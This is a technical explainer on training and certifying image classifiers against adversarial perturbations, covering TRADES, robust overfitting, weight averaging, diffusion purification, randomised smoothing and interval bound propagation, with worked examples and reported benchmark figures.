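$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

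where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images and the second rewards stable ones. The weight β sets the balance between them.

Suppose a network assigns a cat picture probabilities of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the worst attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.31. A second network assigns 50% to each class for every picture, so its first term is 0.69 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the totals are 0.42 and 0.69, so training favours the first network. With β = 6, they are 1.97 and 0.69, so training favours the second, whose predictions are stable only because they are the same for every picture.

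The second term needs no label. The divergence is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from a small random change.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on an 18-layer network without extra data. Wang and colleagues did the same for WRN-28-10 with a million generated images:

| Weight β | No extra images: clean | No extra images: robust | 1 million generated: clean | 1 million generated: robust |
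|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | | |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | | |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 8 | | | 90.3% | 63.2% |

The two halves used different attacks (20-step PGD and AutoAttack), so only the changes within each half are comparable. Without extra images, raising β from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. With generated images, the same change raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3, and raising β beyond 5 lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. MNIST shows hardly any trade-off. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

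TRADES can also produce misleading results. *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. Unusually good TRADES results therefore need the same checks as results from any other defence.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, it is common to train for as long as possible, because test performance rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training is different. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the learning rate (the size of each update) first dropped, halfway through training. It then fell to 48.6% by the end, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They found this robust overfitting on every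 dataset they tried:

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These figures were measured with PGD, so AutoAttack would give lower ones. Robust accuracy also fell late in training with L2 attacks. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but it didn't prevent the fall, and peak robust accuracy was lower.

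The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The trainer holds out some training images, measures the network's accuracy on attacked versions of them at regular intervals, and keeps the version of the network that does best. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% accuracy under attack from an 18-layer network, close to the 53.3% that choosing the version on the test set would have given.

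This result also reduces the credit TRADES deserves. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, against 47.0% for the network that Mądry's group had trained. Under the same attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point, and TRADES dropped to 49.4% when they ran it to the end. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping training early. The 56.6% and 57.7% figures are slightly too high because both versions were chosen using the test set.

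Rice and colleagues then tested other standard remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, tuning each one:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| MixUp (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
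| 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

The extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and they did so only when combined with it, because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs even late in training.

Training on generated images largely removes the problem. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, the drop from the best epoch to the last was 9.1 points with no generated images, 5.4 with 100,000, 0.8 with 200,000, and essentially zero with 500,000 or more. They still stop early by default because it does no harm, but with 20 million images it changed the result by at most 0.3 points.

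Researchers still debate the cause of robust overfitting. The usual explanation is that the training set is too small for robust generalization, which is consistent with the effect of generated images. Another is that attacks make some training labels wrong.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

Weight averaging keeps a second copy θ′ of the network's parameters, which follows the first with a delay. After every update,

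$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

and the finished classifier uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, the copy averages over roughly the last thousand updates. That is about ten epochs in the experiments of Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*.

Averaging alone helped little. It raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on randomly shifted crops of the images from 53.7% to 54.4%. It helped far more when combined with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one training image with a patch from another. Without averaging, training with CutMix reached about 52.5%, slightly worse than with crops, but averaging raised this to 57.5%.

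Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the average as an ensemble that takes little compute. They compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 test images, each got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Combining networks that fail on different images removes some of the failures. This only works well if the later snapshots are as good as the earlier ones. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so a long average includes bad networks. The best τ in that case was 0.9925, which averages over about 130 updates. With CutMix, which prevented the overfitting, a longer average was always better.

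MixUp also prevented the overfitting but gained only 0.9 points over random crops, compared with 3.1 for CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp's blending destroys fine local detail, which CutMix's pasting mostly preserves. Random cropping matters more than either. With no augmentation, the same network reached 42.3%, or 49.7% with weight averaging.

Elaborate augmentation no longer helped when Wang and colleagues trained with a million generated images. Of the six schemes they compared, none did better than ordinary crops and flips, which gave 63.4%, while CutMix gave 62.8%. Gowal and colleagues had earlier found CutMix compatible with generated images, so implementation details may matter. Weight averaging is a safer choice. It still helped when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 real images and the overfitting disappeared. Wang and colleagues use it in all their models but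 do not measure what it contributes.

### Softened labels

A normal training label puts all its weight on one class. Label smoothing spreads a small share s of that weight equally over all the classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the right class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01, so extreme confidence no longer lowers the training loss. Researchers first used this to reduce robust overfitting, but a little smoothing still helps when training on generated images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, s = 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.8% to 63.4% and clean accuracy from 90.4% to 91.1%. The gain is small but probably real, since five repeated runs of the better setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. Robust accuracy did not improve with s = 0.4.

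A second network can also supply the soft targets. In *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a small "guide" network learns from clean images and true labels, while the large network learns to give the same outputs on attacked images as the guide gives on clean ones. An extra loss pulls the guide towards the large network's outputs, which lowers the guide's own accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a moderately inaccurate guide makes the large network more robust than a very accurate one does, presumably because the less accurate guide's targets are easier to match under attack. They report gains over earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The method requires training a second network and tuning another weight.

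### Network size and batch size

Larger networks are more robust across the sizes tested. With weight averaging and ordinary crops, Rebuffi and colleagues got 50.5% robust accuracy from an 18-layer network, 54.4% from WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters, and 57.2% from WRN-70-16 with 267 million. CutMix added 1.8 to 3.6 points at each size. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks overfit, losing a lot of robust accuracy late in training, but their best and final robust accuracy still improve with width, at least for large networks.

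Larger models keep this advantage when trained with generated data. In Wang and colleagues' runs with a million generated images and 400 epochs, WRN-70-16 beat WRN-28-10 by 2.2 points. With 50 million images and longer training, the gap was 3.5 points, though those two runs differed in length and batch size.

Batch size, the number of images per update, also matters. In earlier work without extra data, a batch size of 128 worked best. With 5 million generated images, increasing it from 128 to 2,048 raised robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%, three times the gain from label smoothing. Larger batches need more memory but no extra passes over the data.

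For high-dimensional data, Xiong and colleagues also recommend Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many possible settings of the weights. The paper they cite is about gradient-based attacks, and random weights can make such attacks fail even when the model isn't robust, so it is weak support for choosing a different kind of model.

### Attacked images with the wrong label

Adversarial training assumes that an attacked image still shows its original class. Bartoldson's group found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer do, so training on them means training on wrong labels. According to Xiong and colleagues, Dong and colleagues showed that this kind of label noise grows with the perturbation budget. They reached higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by leaving out low-confidence examples made with a large perturbation.

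Dong and colleagues offer this noise as an explanation for robust overfitting. If networks learn correct labels before wrong ones, as in Sanyal's MNIST experiment, then stopping early would avoid fitting the mislabeled examples. Softened labels would also help, because they train the network to be less confident in a label that may be wrong. Filtering out images with low confidence is riskier, because a network can also have low confidence in an attacked image that is simply hard, and hard examples are the most useful ones for adversarial training. The filter is most attractive when the attack budget is large relative to the differences between classes, and there is little reason to use it on MNIST at a budget of 0.1.

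### Rare classes and additional tasks

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so benchmarks on it can't show how class imbalance affects robustness. Suppose a test set is 95% cars and 5% bicycles, and a classifier has 70% robust accuracy on cars but only 10% on bicycles. Its overall robust accuracy is 67%, which looks fine despite the poor result on bicycles.

Xiong and colleagues report that class imbalance biases robust training towards the common classes, and recommend giving rare classes more weight in the loss. The weight is typically proportional to 1/n for a class with n training images. They also mention scale-invariant classifiers, which don't favour a common class merely because its last-layer weights have grown larger. Neither method adds information about the rare classes. If a class has 50 images and each counts a hundred times as much, the network may overfit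 those 50, so robust accuracy is best measured per class on held-out images.

Training on several tasks at once is another of the survey's suggestions. Mao and colleagues trained networks to, for instance, locate objects and estimate their distance using one shared representation. To disrupt every task, an attacker has to follow the average of the tasks' gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If m gradients each have length 1 and every pair has cosine ρ, their average has length

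$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

A small attack does half as much damage when there are four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0). With four closely related tasks (ρ = 0.9), it does 0.96 times as much, so the benefit almost disappears. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that highly correlated tasks don't help.

The cancellation only protects against an attacker who wants to break all the tasks, because one who targets only the distance estimate can follow that task's gradient alone. Xiong and colleagues say that multi-task training also made networks more robust to these single-task attacks. That needs a different explanation, perhaps that the shared representation is better. The method also requires labels for every task, so it suits datasets that already have them.

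### L1 constraints in high dimension

For high-dimensional data, Xiong and colleagues advise limiting the L1 norm of the weights instead of the usual L2 norm, citing work by Yin and colleagues. For a linear classifier, this limits the damage from an L∞ attack of size ε, which can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁. If training only keeps ‖w‖₂ below 1, ‖w‖₁ can still be as large as √d. That is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so an attack at ε = 8/255 could lower the score by up to 1.74. Keeping ‖w‖₁ below 1 limits the drop to 0.03, however many pixels there are. Yin and colleagues proved that the gap between robust error on training data and on new data can grow with the dimension unless the L1 norm is limited.

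An L1 limit also shrinks the useful part of the score. It works best when a few features carry most of the evidence, as in the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. When the evidence is spread evenly over all the pixels, the limit shrinks the useful part along with the damage an attack can do.

The L1 penalty has so far not helped deep networks. In Rice and colleagues' comparison, it finished training with slightly higher robust accuracy than the L2 penalty (47.0% against 44.8%), but its best accuracy during training was lower than L2's, and both finished well below early stopping. The advice to use an L1 penalty is sound for linear models under L∞ attack but unproven elsewhere.

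### Pruning for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored point, so it has no weights to train. For these classifiers, Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest training points needed to leave any two points with different labels more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move an input.

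Take ten positions on a line, with seven training points and a budget of 0.9:

```
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
label      A  A  A  .  .  .  B  A  B  B
```

The A at position 7 is only 1 away from the B's on either side, but the rule requires at least 1.8. Deleting that A resolves both conflicts. Before the deletion, an attacker could get a new B at 6.2 misclassified by moving it to 6.6, where the A at 7 was its closest point. Afterwards, the only boundary is at 4, and the attacker can't push this input below 5.3.

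If the A at 7 was mislabelled or a freak, pruning it has improved the classifier. But if, say, a tenth of all A's fall near 7, the classifier will mistake new ones there for B's even without an attack. Pruning separates the classes in the training set and moves the classifier's boundary, but it doesn't change the distribution that future inputs come from.

The stored points completely determine a nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary, so deleting the right ones moves it effectively. A neural network's boundary depends much less directly on its training points, and Xiong and colleagues note that selecting samples this way doesn't work for more complex classifiers. Standard image datasets would probably have few points to delete anyway, since Bhagoji's group measured distances between classes far larger than the usual perturbation budgets.

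### Purification at test time

All of these choices are made before the classifier goes into use. Purification instead cleans each input just before classification, and can sit in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. The current versions use a diffusion model:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level, removing the noise in many small steps.
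3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise should hide the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model should then restore a typical, harmless image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Nie and colleagues that clean and attacked images become indistinguishable as the noise increases. The theorem gives little assurance at practical noise levels. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, someone who knew both versions of the image could tell which one a noisy copy came from more than 99.9% of the time. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model ignoring a perturbation that is still present. Much more noise would hide the perturbation but would also destroy the picture, and the model might then produce a realistic image of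 the wrong class, such as a dog instead of a cat.

Purification is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet images using one high-end H100 processor. The method of Nie and colleagues took 4.1 seconds per image, and a stronger method that repeats the process eight times took 47 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which needs only 29 steps, took 1.1 seconds. An adversarially trained network doesn't have this extra delay.

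Early tests with AutoAttack gave promising results, but purification is hard to attack properly because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step and the result is different each time. According to Talluri's summary, a 2025 paper by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had computed these gradients incorrectly and had tried each attacked image only once. With both problems fixed, robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. A second group independently confirmed the finding.

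An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If an attacked image fools the classifier on 30% of runs, the defence will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

NADD, a newer purification method, adds more noise than earlier ones and corrects the image during denoising to control its distance from the input. If the result is too far from the input, it may show something else, and if it is too close, it may keep the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training, but Huang and colleagues reached 56.4% with adversarial training in the same year. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but adversarial training is certainly not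 behind purification.

The figure also calls for caution because Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the added noise works partly by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. This resembles the random gradients that Athalye's group learned to average away in 2018. NADD takes few steps, so an attacker can compute its full gradient, which makes a fair test easier. But someone other than its designers still needs to confirm the figure with an attack that uses many random draws. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench leaves out defences that use randomness at test time for this reason.

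### Guidelines

| Choice | When it applies | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with TRADES, β about 5 or 6 | Image classifiers with a known norm and budget | Strong, though its lead over plain adversarial training with early stopping is small | Often more than ten times the time of ordinary training; some clean accuracy |
| Early stopping | Always with little data; optional from about 500,000 generated CIFAR-10 images | Strong, on four datasets | About 1,000 held-out images and regular attacks on them |
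| Weight averaging | Always | Good; nobody cited here has isolated its effect with generated images | One extra copy of the weights |
| CutMix with weight averaging | No extra images | Good without extra images; no gain with a million generated ones | Almost none |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | With generated images | Moderate: about half a point on one dataset | None |
| Larger network | Whenever compute allows | Strong, with and without generated images | More compute in training and in use |
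| Larger batches | Millions of generated images | Moderate: 1.6 points on one dataset | Memory |
| Filtering doubtful attacked images | Budgets large enough to change what an image shows | Limited | May discard useful hard examples |
| Reweighting rare classes | Imbalanced datasets | Limited | Risk of overfitting the rare classes |
| Training on several tasks | Labels exist for tasks that are only weakly related | Limited | Extra labels |
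| L1 limit on the weights | Linear models, many features, L∞ attacks | Proved for linear models; no benefit in one test on a deep network | Weaker signal if the evidence is spread over many features |
| Adversarial pruning | Nearest-neighbour classifiers | Moderate there; not useful for neural networks | Errors on real but unusual inputs |
| Diffusion purification | Only where retraining is impossible and slow answers are acceptable | Weak: earlier results collapsed under better attacks in 2025 | Roughly 1 to 47 seconds per ImageNet picture |

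## How is a guarantee computed for a trained classifier?

A certificate must cover every allowed change to the input at once, because there are too many to check one by one. Even an attacker who could only raise or lower each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by exactly 8/255 would have 2³⁰⁷² options. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. It works with networks of any size, but mainly for L2 budgets. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take under the allowed changes. It suits L∞ budgets and has so far worked best on small networks.

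### Randomised smoothing

Start with any trained network f. To classify an image x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on the result, and repeat with fresh noise many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f assigns a share p of all noisy copies to the winning class, with p above one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that g gives the same answer for every change to x whose L2 length is below

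$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, more than twice the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28, which is far larger than any attack this radius covers.

The proof looks for the worst network consistent with what we know. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. We know only that f gives the winning class to a share p of the copies around x, so we ask which such f would lose the most votes after the move. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, it is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes after the move is

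$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and every other f keeps at least as many. In the example, the winning class keeps at least 91% of the votes after an attack of length 0.5 and at least 63% after one of length 1. The guaranteed share reaches one half at length 1.16.

No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat boundary is always possible. The certificate may still be very loose for a particular network. The same paper constructs a classifier whose smoothed version keeps the same prediction under an attack of any size, but whose certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

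### The number of noisy copies

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p that holds with 99.9% probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

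The second sample has to be fresh because the candidate class may have been the most common in the first sample partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as the candidate class, the lower bound on its probability is about 0.989, which gives a radius less than 2% shorter than the observed 0.99 would.

Sampling matters more when the network is almost always right. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is still only 0.001^(1/n), since a slightly smaller p could have produced the same run of luck. This caps the radius:

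| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Near the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies increases the radius by only 14% to 19%. More noise raises the cap in proportion, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the 2019 paper reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with 67% clean accuracy. Radius 3 required σ = 1, with 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy. The networks were trained on noisy images because networks trained only on clean images often misclassify noisy ones.

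Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions, even inside the certified radius, by finding a change that leaves the vote nearly tied. This is possible because the theorem covers the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, not the sampled vote that a user sees.

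The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be an ensemble. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) smooths a weighted ensemble of networks trained with different noise levels. This takes more computation than smoothing a single network, because every noisy copy of the input has to pass through every member.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network's calculation by a lower and an upper bound. For a layer that computes Wz + b, let μ be the centre of the input interval and r its half-width. The output interval has

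$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new ends.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2-0.5$$

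It answers "cat" if m is positive and "dog" otherwise. At x = (0.7, 0.4), h₁ is 1.1, h₂ is 0.3 and m is 0.3, so the answer is "cat". Now let an attacker move each input by up to ε:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for h₁ | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Interval for h₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lower bound on m from IBP | 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| True minimum of m | 0.2 | 0.1 |

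In this example, the network is robust up to ε = 0.15, but IBP can prove this only up to 0.075, so it certifies the image at 0.05 but not at 0.1. Its lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. No single attack can produce both, because the smallest h₁ requires a low x₁ and the largest h₂ requires a high x₁. IBP discards such connections after every layer, so in a deep network the error grows with each layer.

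Exact verifiers avoid the error by splitting the problem into cases, for instance according to whether each ReLU is on or off. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Practical verifiers combine case-splitting with bounds tighter than IBP's, and stop at a time limit.

### Certified training

The network above simplifies to m = 2x₂ − 0.5 whenever both neurons are on. IBP would give the exact bound for a network that computed this formula directly. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, and certified training uses this difference. In its basic form, it computes the worst margins that IBP allows for each training image and minimises the loss at those margins. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so lowering it makes the network robust and easy to verify.

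However, keeping all the intervals narrow restricts what the network can learn. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on attacked images, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and can be low even when a better attack exists. The best recent methods minimise a mixture of the interval-based loss and the adversarial loss.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduce one called AD-CERT. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially, and then train a "student" of the same design with the loss

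$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{T}(x)\,\|\,p_{S}(\hat x)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

where p_T(x) lists the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image, and p_S(x̂) lists the student's on an attacked copy. The first term makes the student answer attacked images as the teacher answers clean ones, and the second keeps it verifiable. The weight α is small. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first too, and then collapsed.

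IBP is usually too loose for the final certificate, so a stronger verifier computes it by splitting the problem into cases. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP's tends to give worse certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work for the explanation that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes them hard to minimise.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

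The AD-CERT results put certified accuracy beside accuracy under AutoAttack, at the same L∞ budget and for the same network:

| Dataset and budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
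| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two measurements determine the student's true robust accuracy to within a percentage point, but that accuracy is low. The record network of Bartoldson's group kept 73.7% accuracy under attack at this budget, about twice the student's certified accuracy. Only about 6 points of that 38-point gap separate the student from its own teacher. The rest is the difference between the seven-layer teacher and a very large network trained on 300 million generated images. Verifiers can't yet handle networks of that size, so certification requires a smaller network, which loses some accuracy.

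Melis and colleagues estimate the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero. They tested ten images per setting, and the verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds. Zero successes in ten tries would not be surprising even if the true rate were 20%.

These were the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison. SortNet, whose design prevents it from amplifying L∞ changes, did better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.4%, but reached only 18.2% on TinyImageNet.

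*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 for L2 budgets. At radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, it reports certified accuracy of 43.4% for plain randomised smoothing, 51.4% for an adaptive version, and 56.7% for its own method, HyCAS. At the same budget, one of the networks that Huang's group trained against L∞ attacks was 66.1% accurate under attack.

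The 56.7% may not be a valid certificate. HyCAS is a stack of blocks that can each at most double the distance between two inputs, and Dhar and colleagues apply the same limit to the whole stack. In general, though, two such blocks in a row can quadruple the distance, and ten can multiply it by 1,024. HyCAS certifies a radius of Δ/4, where Δ is the gap between the top two class scores. If ten blocks did multiply distances by 1,024, the valid radius would be Δ/2,048. The 56.7% should count as certified only if something else keeps the whole stack from more than doubling distances.

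### How the data affect the radius

Smoothing and IBP assume nothing about the distribution of images, so a certificate holds even if the input is pure noise. The data matter indirectly, because they determine how well a network can recognise noisy images and therefore how large p and σ can be.

For example, if a classifier shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image with the same p, so the L2 radius is four times as large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives this as a reason not to worry about high-resolution images.

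An L∞ guarantee needs all of that extra radius, because a change of at most ε per value can have an L2 length of ε√d, where d is the number of values. An L2 radius R therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1.16, this is 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image. In practice, the L2 radius hasn't grown with d. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that p is nearly the same across datasets of different dimension, and they use the same three noise levels for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

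#### Low-rank representations

Awasthi and colleagues (2020) combine smoothing with a low-rank projection. Their classifier projects the image onto r of the directions in which images vary most, and smoothing then works as before. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, but if r is 200, a length of only about 7 remains after the projection. Because the projection removes most of the noise while keeping most of the picture, p rises at the same σ. The projection can't lengthen the attack, so the formula for R still holds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method gave larger L2 certificates than earlier smoothing methods.

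The projection Π can also improve the conversion to L∞. Only the part of the attack that survives the projection matters, so √d gives way to

$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi\delta\|_2$$

and the L∞ radius is R divided by this number. It lies between √r and √d, which in the example means between 14 and 55. At the lower end, a radius of 1.16 would guarantee 21/255 instead of 5.3/255.

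But if the r directions include overall brightness, an attacker can brighten every pixel equally. The whole change then survives the projection, so the number is √d and there is no gain. The main directions of variation in photographs usually include one close to overall brightness. The result is better if the budget limits each coordinate of the representation, such as each frequency component, instead of each pixel. The attacker can then change only r coordinates, and the number is exactly √r. Awasthi and colleagues report their large L∞ improvements for changes measured in the representation, so the figures aren't directly comparable with results for pixel budgets. Computing the number exactly is hard in general, but an upper bound is enough for a valid certificate, and Awasthi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding one.

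#### Where the errors lie

The standard certificate has to allow for a flat boundary close to the image. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, that boundary would be 1.16 away, and about 1% of even the shorter noise vectors would cross it and cause errors. If a network makes no errors on the shorter noise vectors, its boundary can't be both flat and that close, and a larger radius may be provable.

Li and colleagues build a certificate on this observation. They call a network concentrated at an image if it classifies correctly under essentially all noise vectors shorter than some length T, where T is chosen so that a fixed share of the noise is shorter. Under this condition, and with a modified noise distribution that produces short vectors more often, they prove that for large enough d

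$$R\;\ge\;0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Dividing by √d gives an L∞ radius of 0.02σ at any resolution. At σ = 0.5 the radius is about 2.6/255, three times the figure above for a 224 × 224 image.

The method checks concentration rather than assuming it. It draws half of its noisy copies from a second noise distribution, for example one cut off at length T, and measures how often the network classifies them correctly. It then computes the largest radius consistent with the network's measured accuracy under both distributions. If the network isn't concentrated, the radius is smaller but the certificate is still valid.

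However, no finite sample can show that there are no errors, and Li and colleagues found that allowing for even a tiny error rate quickly suppresses the growth with √d. With 100,000 copies in total, certified accuracy at radius 2 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10, for networks trained on noisy images. Ordinary Gaussian noise with a stronger training method and the standard certificate still did as well or slightly better.

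### From certified images to a certified population

AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from 3,584 of 10,000 test images. For new images from the same source, the share may differ by chance. If the test images are independent draws, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3584\times0.6416}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0048,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 34.9% to 36.8%. This is a guarantee about the population distribution, and its width depends only on the measured share and the number of test images. The complexity of the network doesn't matter as long as nobody used the test images to train or choose it.

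The interval is wide compared with many reported improvements. AD-CERT's lead over the next-best ReLU method in this setting is 0.32 points. Testing both methods on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals would be, but results also vary between training runs. When Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings, certified accuracy was 35.60%, 0.24 points lower. ImageNet results are even less precise. The 49% from 2019 comes from 500 images, so its interval is about 45% to 53%.

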